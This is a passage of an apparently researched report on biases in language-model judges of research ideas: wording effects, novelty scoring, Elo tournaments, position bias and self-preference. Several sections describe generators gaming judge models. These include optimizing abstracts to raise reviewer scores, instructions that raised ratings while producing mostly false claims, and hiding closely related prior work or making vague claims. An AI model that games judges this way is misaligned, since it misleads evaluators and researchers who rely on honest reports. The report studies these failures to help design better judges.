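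Assertive novelty claims raised the average score by 0.19 points over the original, and cautious ones lowered it by 0.35. This gap of 0.54 was the second largest of any feature, after evidence at 0.59. The assertive version scored 6 or more, which the researchers treat as a weak accept, 12 percentage points more often than the cautious one. This experiment supports a causal version of the REF result, at least for machine-learning papers. Novelty and evidence framing also affected scores for contribution and soundness more than scores for presentation, which suggests the models treated a change in wording as a change in the research.

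There are two reasons for caution about these results. First, some rewrites may have slightly changed a paper's substance. The rewriting models were told to preserve the science, but they were free to change captions, tables and discussion, and automatic checks covered only things like citations and code. Second, the reviewers differed a good deal. Claude Sonnet 5 tended to score rewritten papers about 0.2 points below the originals whatever the change, though it also scored assertive claims of novelty above cautious ones.

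Stricter instructions lowered scores but didn't reduce the bias. In one condition, Ming Li and colleagues asked the models for concrete evidence behind any high rating and told them not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Scores fell by an average of 1.36 points, but the average gap between assertive and cautious novelty claims grew from 0.47 to 0.61.

Low original scores tended to rise after rewriting and high ones tended to fall, whichever direction the rewrite took. Part of this is regression to the mean, since an extreme score is often partly luck and the next is likely to be closer to average. The preference for assertive wording was clearest for papers in the middle of the scale. If the same holds for ideas, wording will matter most when a judge has no strong view of an idea's merit.

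### Confidence, or the absence of doubt

*Style Over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested confident language separately from claims of novelty, using 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in a confident style and in a cautious one, at about the same length. The confident version used more *boosters*, such as "clearly", and fewer *hedges*, such as "may". For example, "the rewrite should preserve the scientific content" became "the rewrite preserves the scientific content". Six models reviewed the papers on a ten-point scale, and the researchers counted scores above 4.5 as acceptance.

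| Reviewer | Original score | Confident score | Cautious score | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
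| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six models scored the confident version higher more often than the cautious one, from 1.3 times as often (Gemini 3.5 Flash) to 7 times as often (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Gemma and Qwen scored nearly every paper well above the threshold, so the wording almost never changed their decisions.

Some changed decisions are only noise. Another pair of rewrites from the same experiment, in which Opus 5 imitated native and non-native writers of English, gives a sense of how many. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the native version of 7.5% of papers and only the non-native version of 8.5%, so its decisions often changed but showed no clear preference. By comparison, 21.0% against 2.8% is a strong effect. Gemini's 15.1% against 10.1% is much weaker, because its decisions changed about 11% of the time in each direction for the native and non-native pair.

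The confident versions didn't reliably score higher than the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma gave them significantly higher scores, while Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini scored the originals higher. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals. This makes sense because the cautious versions departed much further from normal writing, with 13.6 hedges per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions.

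Macharla Vasu and colleagues also changed hedges and boosters separately and had three of the models review the edited texts. Adding hedges to the confident version lowered scores from all three. Removing its boosters had a significant effect only on Sonnet 4.6's scores. Adding boosters to the cautious version lowered scores, perhaps because "clearly" and "may" sound odd close together. Hedging therefore seems to lower scores more than emphasis raises them. A generator that hedges a lot could score higher by dropping "may" and "perhaps", but only once, and one that already writes confidently has little left to gain.

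Losing those hedges from an automated search's ideas would still be harmful, because later readers couldn't tell which claims were uncertain. Confident wording raised scores for soundness, significance and evidence with all six models, and significance in this rubric includes whether the contribution is novel.

A judge can agree closely with people and still favor confident wording. Sonnet 4.6 showed the strongest preference for confidence, yet its scores for the original papers were closer to the average human score than a typical human reviewer's were. Comparing scores on original papers is unlikely to reveal this bias because only a few of them are heavily hedged.

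### Searching for the abstract that a judge likes best

The experiments described so far tried each style once, without feedback from the judge, whereas a generator in training gets feedback constantly. Lin Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, came closer to this by searching for wording that the judge would reward. They changed only the abstract, which makes up about 3.5% of a typical conference paper.

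The search works like best-of-several selection, repeated:

1. A language model writes several new abstracts for a paper, usually four.
2. A reviewer model reviews the paper six times with each abstract.
3. The program keeps the abstract with the best average rating if it beats the current one.
4. It uses the winner as the starting point for the next round, for five rounds.

The new abstracts were written in three ways. One preserved the meaning, one was written afresh from a summary of the paper, and one exaggerated the contribution. For about 38% of 80 rejected conference papers, the best of the three versions produced a statistically significant rise in rating. Among those successes, the average rise on a ten-point scale was 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. Three attempts at the usual 5% threshold could produce up to 15% apparent successes by luck, so some of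 the 38% is probably noise, though most of it isn't.

Fresh abstracts worked better than exaggeration with both reviewers, even though they were slightly less fluent by the researchers' measure. As with the full-paper rewrites, scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation. Lin Li and colleagues conclude that the search exploited how the abstract framed the work, not how smoothly it read. They don't identify which words or features had this effect. Because the program needed only the scores to find wording that worked, a list of known biases may not be enough to defend a judge.

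A longer search can raise ratings further. For one paper on which the original search had failed to produce a significant gain, the researchers ran 50 rounds instead of five and used more reviews per abstract, and the rating rose by about another point. This result comes from a single paper, but training a generator involves far more attempts than either search. Abstracts written to raise one reviewer model's ratings also raised those of other models, less often but by similar amounts when they did. Replacing the judge after training may therefore remove only part of the problem.

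Two similar experiments support the general result. Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, showed a model its earlier paraphrases and their scores, and asked for paraphrases that would score higher. Scores rose with all three reviewer models on papers from five conferences, and human checkers confirmed that the paraphrases kept the meaning. Paraphrasing the submission again before review removed part of the gain, which suggests that some of the gain depended on exact wording.

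In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) revised how papers were presented while keeping their scientific content fixed. They found that changing how a reviewer understood a paper raised scores far more than polishing its surface did. Rewording to answer specific criticisms often backfired. By the same pattern, a pitch for the screw sorter would gain more from presenting it as a new way for robots to sense materials than from polishing its sentences. That reframing might also make the idea seem more interesting to a person, with good reason if the broader description is accurate. Telling whether the description is inflated requires knowledge of what the idea can do, which the judge often lacks.

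### How large the effects are

The two experiments that rewrote whole papers used similar ten-point scales, so their results can be roughly compared. The confidence row below averages results from the six reviewers tested by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, and the other rows come from Ming Li and colleagues. Each row gives the judges' preferred wording first.

| Change in wording | First wording against the original | Second wording against the original | Gap |
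|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasize the evidence / play it down | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Assert novelty / state it cautiously | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Describe a broad scope / a narrow one | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Sound confident / hedge | −0.10 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| Signpost contributions / work them into the text | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Use formal technical language / plain language | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
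| Use complex vocabulary and sentences / simple ones | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

Small differences between rows mean little, because the two experiments used different reviewers and rewriters, and there is no common unit for how much a rewrite changes. But wording that makes a claim about the research had much larger effects than vocabulary or sentence structure. These gaps are also small compared with the randomness in a single review. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues had models review the same papers repeatedly, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5 to 1.2 points, though much of that randomness would average out over a long training run.

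The evidence for a keyword effect is weaker. The REF originality gaps were 0.07 to 0.13 on a scale three points wide, or about 2 to 4% of its range, compared with 6% for the gap between assertive and cautious claims of novelty. The REF figures are also correlations, and the rewrites changed how whole papers presented their claims. Neither study added the word "novel" to an otherwise identical text, so the effect of the word alone is unknown.

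The effect of length is even less clear. SciStyleBench includes a wordier version of each idea but doesn't report its effect separately, and the confidence experiment kept length about the same. Kousha and Thelwall cite their own earlier work on REF articles, which suggests that ChatGPT is more favorable than experts to long and complex abstracts. That finding is also only a correlation, and Ming Li and colleagues found no support for the complexity part when they changed vocabulary and sentence structure directly. It's unclear whether the length part would hold up better, and on ordinary chat answers, some judge families prefer longer answers while others prefer shorter ones.

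For a generator, the gain over its current drafts matters more than the total gap. The original papers came from researchers already trying to impress reviewers, which may be why hedging lowered their scores far more than extra confidence raised them. A model that writes plainly or cautiously would have more to gain from added confidence. Emphasizing evidence produced the largest gain over the originals, but an untested idea has no results to emphasize unless the generator invents some. Claims of novelty and contribution need no results, and a short pitch contains much less text that could contradict them.

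## Judged novelty compared with the research record

The rewriting experiments measured the effect of wording, which matters most when a judge detects little difference in merit. To find out how much a judge's novelty scores reflect real novelty, researchers have to compare them with outside evidence, such as later publications, expert opinion or experimental results.

### Ideas that later papers matched

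Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, used later publications as the research record. Llama 3.3 wrote 200 ideas on ten AI topics. For half of them, it started from an existing paper and could retrieve others published before June 2023. For the other half, it was given only the topic's name. Another model, Qwen3-32B, scored every idea from 1 to 10 for novelty, feasibility, expected impact and overall quality.

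Jiang then compared the ideas with 27,589 papers published in the 30 months from June 2023:

1. An embedding model encodes each idea and each paper's title and abstract.
2. The program finds the 20 papers most similar to the idea and keeps those with a similarity of at least 0.96.
3. Each remaining paper gets an impact score, with its citations rescaled to run from 0 to 1: impact = 0.6 × citations + 0.4 if it appeared at a leading conference.
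4. The idea gets the score of its best match, or zero if nothing matched.

The judge gave ideas written with and without retrieval almost the same overall score (7.44 and 7.40). It rated the ideas written without retrieval higher for novelty (7.11 against 6.68), but 42% of them matched a later paper, compared with 81% of the ideas written with retrieval. Among the ideas written with retrieval, judged novelty had a correlation of −0.29 with the impact score, so ideas rated more novel tended to have slightly lower impact scores. Among those written without it, the correlation was −0.14, which could easily be chance.

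Jiang concludes that judges overvalue ideas that sound novel. One example is a game-theoretic framework for aligning systems of several agents, which scored 8 out of 10 and matched no paper. A more specific proposal for improving image generators scored 7.33 but matched a paper with 53 citations.

But even a perfect judge's novelty scores could correlate negatively with this measure because, as Jiang points out, the method rewards conformity. An idea scores only if somebody published something similar within 30 months, so an unusual idea may get zero, as may a good one that nobody pursued.

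The judge, Qwen3-32B, dates from 2025 and may also have been trained on many of the later papers. An idea that matched a 2024 paper would then be familiar from its training data, and by 2025 the idea was no longer new. The experiment can't rule this out.

The impact score is also crude. Its median for the ideas written with retrieval was 0.403, about what a little-cited paper at a leading conference gets, so it mostly reflects whether an idea resembled any such paper. The comparison between the two groups also depends on the similarity cutoff, because the embedding model gives almost all pairs of AI papers high similarity scores. At a cutoff of 0.93, nearly every idea matched something and the groups' average scores were almost equal, while at 0.965 one average was 3.8 times the other.

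Jiang's result is therefore decent evidence that a high novelty score doesn't predict where research will go. It is weaker evidence that wording inflated the judge's scores, since Jiang didn't vary the wording.

### Judges that rarely call an idea old

Expert reviewers' scores are a more direct standard. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) built a benchmark called RINoBench from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, whose reviewers had scored each paper's novelty. They dropped papers on which the reviewers disagreed by more than a point and converted the average score to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). A language model then reduced each paper to its problem, objective and approach, which left 1,381 usable ideas. The language-model judges read each idea together with the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers.

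Seven models judged the 277 test ideas and gave mostly 3s and 4s. Reviewers had given 15 of the ideas a 1, and no model scored any of those correctly.

Schopf and Färber's main measure is an F1 score for each grade, which is high only if the judge finds most of the ideas that deserve that grade and gives it to few others. They average the five scores so that rare grades count as much as common ones. The best judge, GPT-5, scored 17.2 out of 100, while picking grades at random would score about 18.5 with this mix of grades. The models' grades differed from the reviewers' by 0.93 to 1.04 points on average, which is better than random guessing but worse than the 0.86 from answering 3 every time. Llama 3.3's results are almost exactly what giving every idea a 4 would produce.

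The models' written explanations were much better than their grades. The explanations covered at least 85% of what reviewers had said was already known, and rarely included invented overlaps. A judge could apparently list the earlier work that an idea repeated and still call the idea fairly novel.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, because the reviewers read whole papers and the judges read summaries. Fifteen ideas is also a small sample for showing that judges avoid the lowest grade. However, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, found the same bunching in six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. The best scored 17.1, and only Gemini 3 Pro ever gave the lowest grade correctly.

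Schopf and colleagues suspect that a model's reasoning contains a better judgment than its final grade expresses. They tried to recover it from the model's *hidden state*, the numbers that the network computes internally as it produces each word:

1. The model reasons about an idea's novelty in words, without giving a number.
2. At the end of the reasoning, the program copies the hidden state from the network's last layer.
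3. A simple classifier, trained on ideas with known reviewer grades, predicts the grade from that state.
4. The program adds a description of the predicted grade to the text, and the model writes its justification to fit.

The classifier beat the best alternative for each model by 22.3% on average, and its grades were less bunched. But the scores only rose to between 20.0 and 25.2, which isn't far above random guessing, and the three Qwen3 models still never got the lowest grade right. It's also unclear whether the classifier detects a conclusion the model has reached. With Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 70B, it did slightly better when it used the hidden state from the first word of the reasoning, so it may be picking up features of the idea's text, which a generator could also learn to exploit.

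When a judge compresses its scale, a small bias can earn a generator more reward for a less novel idea. Suppose a judge squeezes five grades of real novelty into scores from 3 to 4, so that each grade is worth a quarter of a point. An idea that deserves a 2 scores 3.25, and one that deserves a 3 scores 3.5. If only the weaker idea claims to be first, and the claim adds 0.3, it wins with 3.55. On a scale that used the full range, it would have lost by 0.7 even with the same bonus.

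This assumes that the judge compresses merit more than the bonus for wording. If it gives only whole numbers, wording will matter only for ideas near the border between 3 and 4, but those are the scores a generator can still change. Training does little to discourage stale ideas, since they get a 3 anyway, and GRPO divides by the group's spread, so any small difference that remains becomes a full-sized training signal. If the search keeps everything that scores at least 3, the judge's high acceptance rate lets stale ideas through regardless of wording.

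### Research questions that look like gaps

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, studied research questions because a judge can rate a question without also evaluating a method. They built RQ-Bench by reconstructing 1,434 questions pursued in 746 recent computer science papers. Six models read the background papers for each question and wrote five questions of their own. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored all the questions for originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap in the literature.

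When the judges scored each question separately, both rated GPT-5.5's best attempt as less obvious than the authors' question in 27.2% of cases. This rose to 49.1% when they saw the questions side by side. As with chat answers, direct comparison turned many ties into preferences, and here they favored the model's questions.

Two experts then compared 50 pairs without knowing who had written which question. They disagreed sharply with the judges about which was less obvious:

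| Evaluator | Chose GPT-5.5's question | Chose the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts agreed with each other on 60% of the pairs, but with the judges on only 22 to 40%. They said that many of GPT-5.5's questions had the form of a research gap but were narrow and close to the background papers. An example would be "Does sorting screws by sound still work in a noisy factory?" Nobody may have tested this, but answering it wouldn't lead to much further research.

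Measuring similarity doesn't catch this narrowness. Two embedding models placed the authors' questions closer to the background papers, on average, than the model-written questions. Asking the judge directly how tightly each question was bound to its sources worked better. On a scale from 0 to 3, Gemini gave the authors' questions an average of 0.47 and each model's least bound questions averages of 1.00 to 1.55. Gemini could therefore detect narrowness but gave it too little weight when rating novelty. A designer could add breadth to the criteria, though a generator might then produce proposals as broad and vague as the game-theoretic framework that scored 8.

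The set-up may explain part of the disagreement. GPT-5.5 had five attempts to the authors' one, which helps when the judge's own scores decide which attempt is best. The authors' papers were also among the most cited in their fields, so an expert might recognize a question that had turned out to be fruitful, while a judge that had seen the paper in training might rate the question as obvious. But these effects would have to be large to turn 14% or 38% into 82%. The five attempts are also realistic for an automated search, which writes many candidates and keeps the one the judge scores highest.

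### When citing earlier work costs novelty

A reference to Hartmann can make the screw-sorting idea look well supported, but when a judge is rating novelty, it can also suggest that Hartmann had the idea first.

Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, encountered this problem in a pilot that compared ways for a model to improve three starting ideas. Their own method made each revision cite the paper or insight behind it, while a rival method revised ideas in response to reviews without looking anything up. A judge that read only the final texts preferred the rival's version all three times. Its explanations repeatedly counted the citations against Li and Chen's version, once because a cited paper had already reported the idea's main hypothesis. The judge found the rival's bolder, unchecked claims more novel.

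Three ideas are too few to show how much the citations reduced judged novelty, especially since the rival method also generated more than twice as much text. The judge may also have been right about that hypothesis, since an idea is less novel if an earlier paper reports its main claim. But the rival's claims might have been just as old, and the judge could not check this. A generator trained on such verdicts would learn to leave out the closest earlier work.

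Authority cues can therefore help or hurt when a judge rates novelty, depending on what the citation reveals. "Hartmann showed the promise of acoustic sensing" might still raise the score because it supports the general direction, but "Hartmann sorted screws by sound in 2021" should lower it because it reveals competing work. Li and Chen didn't test the two kinds of citation separately. If both effects are real, the strategy that earns the most reward is to cite respected work that is only loosely related to the idea and hide the work that matters most for judging its novelty.

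One remedy is to let the judge search the literature. Li and Chen tried this on 26 pairs of ideas. In each pair, one version was the next step that the authors of an early idea had actually taken, reconstructed from the abstract of their later paper with the results removed. The other was a model's single rewrite of the early idea. The same model worded both. The judge compared them in both orders, and Li and Chen counted only consistent verdicts:

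| Criterion | Preferred the authors' version | Preferred the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, text only | 19 | 3 |
| Excitement, text only | 21 | 4 |
| Feasibility, text only | 8 | 16 |
| Effectiveness, text only | 10 | 13 |
| Overall, text only | 13 | 10 |
| Novelty, with a literature search | 13 | 9 |

The text-only verdicts on novelty and excitement are good evidence that such judges' verdicts are informative. They favored what researchers had chosen to pursue, even though the rewrites were longer, averaging 641 words against 504. These results may differ from RQ-Bench's because here one model worded both versions and made only one attempt at the rewrite. The judge was newer than the generator and may have seen some of the later papers. Li and Chen expect that to favor the researchers' version, although familiarity could also make an idea seem less novel.

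The judge with a literature search extracted each version's novelty claims, looked for earlier papers on each claim and decided with those papers in view. The search didn't increase its preference for the authors' version. The two judges reached opposite verdicts on four pairs, and the one with the search preferred the rewrite in all four. This could be chance, but the judge's explanations suggest a reason. The authors' claims were in a crowded field, so the search found similar work. Several of the rewrites' claims were too general to match any paper, and the judge accepted them.

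A judge that searches the research record may reward a generator for making claims too vague to look up. "A robot that sorts screws by the sound they make" is specific enough to search for, but the same robot described as "a new way for machines to perceive matter" is not. Li and Chen propose that the judge record a claim without a match as unsupported. That would stop vague claims from passing as new, but it would also count truly new claims as unsupported, since they have no match either. To tell the two apart, the judge would first have to decide whether a claim is specific enough that a search would have found any existing match.

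### Selecting claims that are unexpected and true

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, found a case where a model's judgments of what was unexpected were useful. They had models make claims about NAS-Bench-201, a published table of how accurate small neural networks are. A typical claim is that changing one part of the network helps more when another part has a particular setting. A program can check each of the 1,740 possible claims of this kind against the table, and 198 of them are true.

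Other models rated every claim in advance, and Yang and Shi converted their ratings into a probability π that the claim would be true. They then scored each set of ten claims:

excess truth = sum of (T − π), where T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one

A true claim with a probability of 30% earns 0.7, while a false claim with a probability of 90% costs 0.9.

Claude Sonnet either wrote ten claims directly or drafted 30 and chose ten in a separate call. An automated search over instructions had found the selection rule, which was to keep claims that Sonnet thought at least 55% likely but expected other models to put below 50%. Yang and Shi fixed their tests before collecting the new data. Selection raised excess truth by 1.77 per set, and the share of true claims went from 79% to 83%. The rule gave an excess of 2.87, compared with 1.32 for choosing ten of the same drafts at random.

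This is evidence against dismissing every model's judgment of what is unexpected. But it comes from one generator and one table, and much of the gain depends on about ten claims that recurred across sets. When measured against Sonnet's own expectations, the gain was no longer clearly above zero once the analysis allowed for that repetition. The rule also may not work as worded, since Sonnet separately rated only 27% of the chosen claims as at least 55% likely, compared with 45% of the dropped ones. The claims also follow a fixed form, which leaves little room for grand framing.

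In another part of the experiment, Yang and Shi rewarded a judge's opinion directly. Claude Opus rated sets of claims for novelty and quality, and an optimizer revised the generator's instructions to raise the total. Beforehand, the ratings had looked informative. Novelty ratings were higher for claims that the other models doubted (a correlation of −0.58 with their expectations), and quality ratings were higher for sets with more true claims (+0.53). The revised instructions raised the ratings but produced far more false claims, including on HPOBench, a second table of results:

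| Table of results | Generator | Judge's total out of 20, before and after | True claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201 | Opus | 8.25 → 8.88 | 87% → 28% |
| NAS-Bench-201 | GPT | 8.04 → 8.63 | 69% → 26% |
| HPOBench | Sonnet | 8.12 → 9.17 | 82% → 43% |
| HPOBench | Opus | 8.17 → 9.96 | 90% → 42% |
| HPOBench | GPT | 8.33 → 8.63 | 89% → 35% |

The revised instructions banned two kinds of claim as obvious to experts, but those were also the kinds most often true. Opus still preferred the new sets in four of six comparisons after Yang and Shi removed the one-sentence explanation attached to each claim, so persuasive prose wasn't the main cause of its preference. A second judge, GPT, rated the new sets higher for novelty and lower for quality in all six comparisons, so adding the two ratings hid most of the loss in quality.

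Yang and Shi tested only one set of optimized instructions, so they can't say how often this would happen. But their result shows a way to exploit a novelty judge that would still work if the judge were less easily swayed by wording. False claims are often unexpected, and they are much easier to produce than unexpected true ones.

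## Idea tournaments: order, authorship and length in pairwise judging

Some systems rank ideas by having a judge compare them two at a time and counting wins and losses, much as chess federations rank players. The best-known example is Co-Scientist, a Google system that proposes hypotheses for scientists to test. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) first described it in a preprint of *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, which *Nature* published on 19 May 2026, according to Nature Asia (2026).

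Co-Scientist is a team of agents, each a Gemini 2.0 model with its own instructions. One agent writes hypotheses, another reviews them, and a third runs the tournament, where novelty is one of the criteria. A fourth writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or adding detail to the leading ones, and these enter the tournament alongside the old ones. Another agent summarizes recurring criticisms, and the program adds the summary to the other agents' prompts. The judge's verdicts therefore influence later ideas even though nobody trains the model.

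### How one match changes two ratings

Co-Scientist uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each new hypothesis starts at 1,200. Before a match between A and B, the ratings give an expected result for A:

expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

After the match, A's rating changes:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual result − expected result)

A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The constant K sets how far one match can move a rating. This example uses 32, a common value in chess.

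Suppose the plain description of the screw-sorting robot has a rating of 1,300, and the grand description enters at 1,200. The grand description's expected result is 0.36. If it wins, it gains 20.5 points and the plain description loses 20.5. If it loses, it drops 11.5 points.

Judge bias enters through the actual result, because the formula counts a win earned by grander wording the same as a win earned by a better idea. If two ideas are equally good but the judge picks the more grandly worded one 60% of the time, their ratings drift apart until the expected win rate is also 60%. That gap is 400 × log₁₀(0.6 / 0.4), or about 70 points, and it grows to 147 points if the judge picks the grander one 70% of the time. Playing more matches measures the gap more precisely but doesn't remove it.

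The way Co-Scientist chooses matches probably makes small biases matter more. It is more likely to pair similar hypotheses, and it prioritizes new and highly ranked ones. Gottweis and colleagues found that hypotheses their system rated as very similar usually differed little in quality, so many matches are between near-equals, and a slight preference for one wording can decide the winner.

Across 203 research goals, the top ratings kept rising as Co-Scientist ran. In a standard Elo system, every point one idea gains is lost by another, so the rise shows that the judge picked later ideas over earlier ones. The later ideas may have been better, or may only have suited the judge better. Gottweis and colleagues checked the ratings on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and found that higher-rated answers were more often correct. But GPQA has an answer key, so this result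 is weak evidence that the ratings track novelty.

The evidence from human experts for Co-Scientist is thin. Experts ranked its output against that of three other models on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give each model an average of 2.5.

*EvoSci* (2026) runs a simpler tournament. Every idea starts with one point and gains another for each win over five rounds. The judge is told that a leading AI conference accepted one of the two ideas and rejected the other, which rules out a tie. An idea that wins 60% of its matches because of its wording would finish, on average, half a point ahead of an equally good rival that wins 50%.

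### Which idea the judge reads first

Gottweis and colleagues tested position bias by having Gemini judge 2,000 pairs of ideas in both orders. With a simple comparison prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash favored the second idea. This preference almost disappeared when the prompt asked for a simulated scientific debate before the verdict. Co-Scientist uses multi-turn debates only for its top-ranked ideas and single-turn comparisons for the rest. If the single-turn comparisons behave like the simple prompt, position bias will mostly affect ideas that haven't yet reached the top.

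Soumik found almost no position bias when he showed five judges 50 pairs of identical answers. The shares of verdicts for the first and second answers differed by at most 0.04. But this is an easy test, because a judge can detect that the answers are identical and call a tie. Soumik also cites a 2026 benchmark by Bellibatlu in which eight of nine judges tended to choose the first option regardless of its content. Lukassen and colleagues, who compared different answers, found only small effects in recent language models. The bias is probably small for a good current judge, but the result with Gemini suggests testing the judge with the tournament's prompt.

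Suppose a judge compares the texts in 80% of matches and picks whichever idea is shown second in the other 20%. The table gives the win rates of three new ideas that would win 70%, 50% and 40% of their matches if the judge always compared the texts.

| Where the program puts the new idea | 70% idea | 50% idea | 40% idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always second | 76% | 60% | 52% |
| Always first | 56% | 40% | 32% |
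| Random order | 66% | 50% | 42% |

Random order moves every win rate towards 50%, so the tournament needs more matches to separate good ideas from bad ones, but it doesn't change which ideas win more than half their matches. The generator can still exploit the judge's taste in wording in the 80% of matches that depend on the texts. It can't influence the 20% decided by order, because the program picks the order at random after the generator has finished writing.

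Judging each pair in both orders, and recording a win only if the verdicts agree, removes the coin toss too. If the judge picks whichever idea comes second, the two verdicts contradict each other and the program records a tie. Elo counts a tie as half a win, so the average result is the same as with random order, but this method has less noise and needs twice as many calls.

Soumik's finding that asking the judge twice turns some correct verdicts into ties is therefore less worrying for Elo tournaments. Such a tie still gives the better idea half a win, the same as it would get on average if the judge were asked once, in random order.

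A better prompt also produces fewer contradictions. When Soumik asked Claude Sonnet 4 to compare ordinary chat answers in both orders, 32.8% of the results were ties. The share fell to 12.5% when the prompt also required step-by-step reasoning and scores on set criteria, and agreement with human preferences rose from 58.8% to 69.5%.

A fixed order is the main exception to the claim that position bias is only noise. In the example, if new ideas always come second and the winner of each match becomes the leader, a reworded copy of the current leader has a 60% chance of replacing it. Even an idea that would lose 60% of its matches without the bias will win slightly more than half of them. The generator can benefit by submitting more entries, without finding any special wording.

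If new ideas always come first, the opposite happens. A new idea would have to deserve to win more than 62.5% of its comparisons to have an even chance, so the search could get stuck on early ideas. Sorting each pair by rating has a similar effect, because the higher-rated idea always gets the same slot. A fixed order does less harm in GRPO if every output is compared with the same reference text. All the outputs in a group then get a similar boost from their position, and subtracting the group's average removes most of it.

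### Does a judge favor its own writing?

A judge that often votes for its own text may be biased, or it may write better than its rivals. Win rates can't distinguish the two, as *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out. To separate them, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts an independent "gold" judgment of the text from the score the judge gives it, which leaves the part of the score that the text's quality doesn't explain.

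That still leaves the possibility that the judge is bad at hard questions. A model that gets a question wrong may also fail to recognize the right answer, and it would then make the same mistake about anybody's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this as follows:

1. They took a question on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer.
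2. They measured the probability that the judge voted for its own answer anyway.
3. They replaced that answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and measured the probability again.
4. They subtracted the second probability from the first.

On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, Gemma 2 9B gave its own worse answers an average probability of 43.5%. This was 22.9 percentage points more than it gave other models' worse answers, so about half of its apparent self-preference remained after this control. For Llama 3.1 8B, only 6.8 of 39.1 points remained. Across 37,448 comparisons with 16 models, 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control.

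This is good evidence that older measurements overstated the bias, but a 10% average may be too low for an interestingness judge. More of the effect remained on instruction and truthfulness tasks than on mathematics, and larger Qwen 2.5 models still showed a clear preference. Most of the judges were from 2024 or earlier. On the open-ended tasks, other models determined which answer was worse, so any bias those models shared would affect the result.

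In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested newer judges on requirements that a program could check, such as whether code passes a test. They measured how often a judge wrongly said an answer met a requirement, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

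| Judge | Following instructions | Code tests | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

The health results are less certain because a majority vote of five models served as the correct answer. GPT-5's ratio for instructions is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 2.53. Still, the effect clearly depends on the judge and the task, and Llama 4 Maverick judged its own health advice more harshly than it judged other models' advice.

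GPT-5 could have reached its ratio of 20 on code without recognizing its own work. If it misunderstands a problem, it may write faulty code and then approve that code because of the same misunderstanding. Pombal and colleagues report self-preference even after controlling for difficulty and judge quality, but those controls may not account for mistakes that a model tends to make both when writing code and when judging it.

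Repeated mistakes could be especially important for novelty. A model that doesn't know about an earlier paper on sorting screws by sound might propose the idea as new and then, as judge, agree. A judge from another model family might know the paper. Access to the literature also helps. When Gottweis and colleagues gave Co-Scientist's reviewer ideas that scientists had already published, it rated their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 without a search and 2.38 with one. This test was close to a best case for search, since the published ideas themselves could be found.

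Pombal and colleagues also found significantly stronger self-preference in pairwise comparisons than in pointwise scores or checks of separate criteria. They suggest that a judge can identify its own text more easily when it sees a competing text beside it. This is a disadvantage of tournaments.

### Recognition or familiarity

Researchers disagree about why any real self-preference remains. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models that were better at recognizing their own text also favored it more. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* instead proposed that a judge favors familiar text, meaning text with low *perplexity* (words the judge can easily predict), and that its own writing usually has low perplexity.

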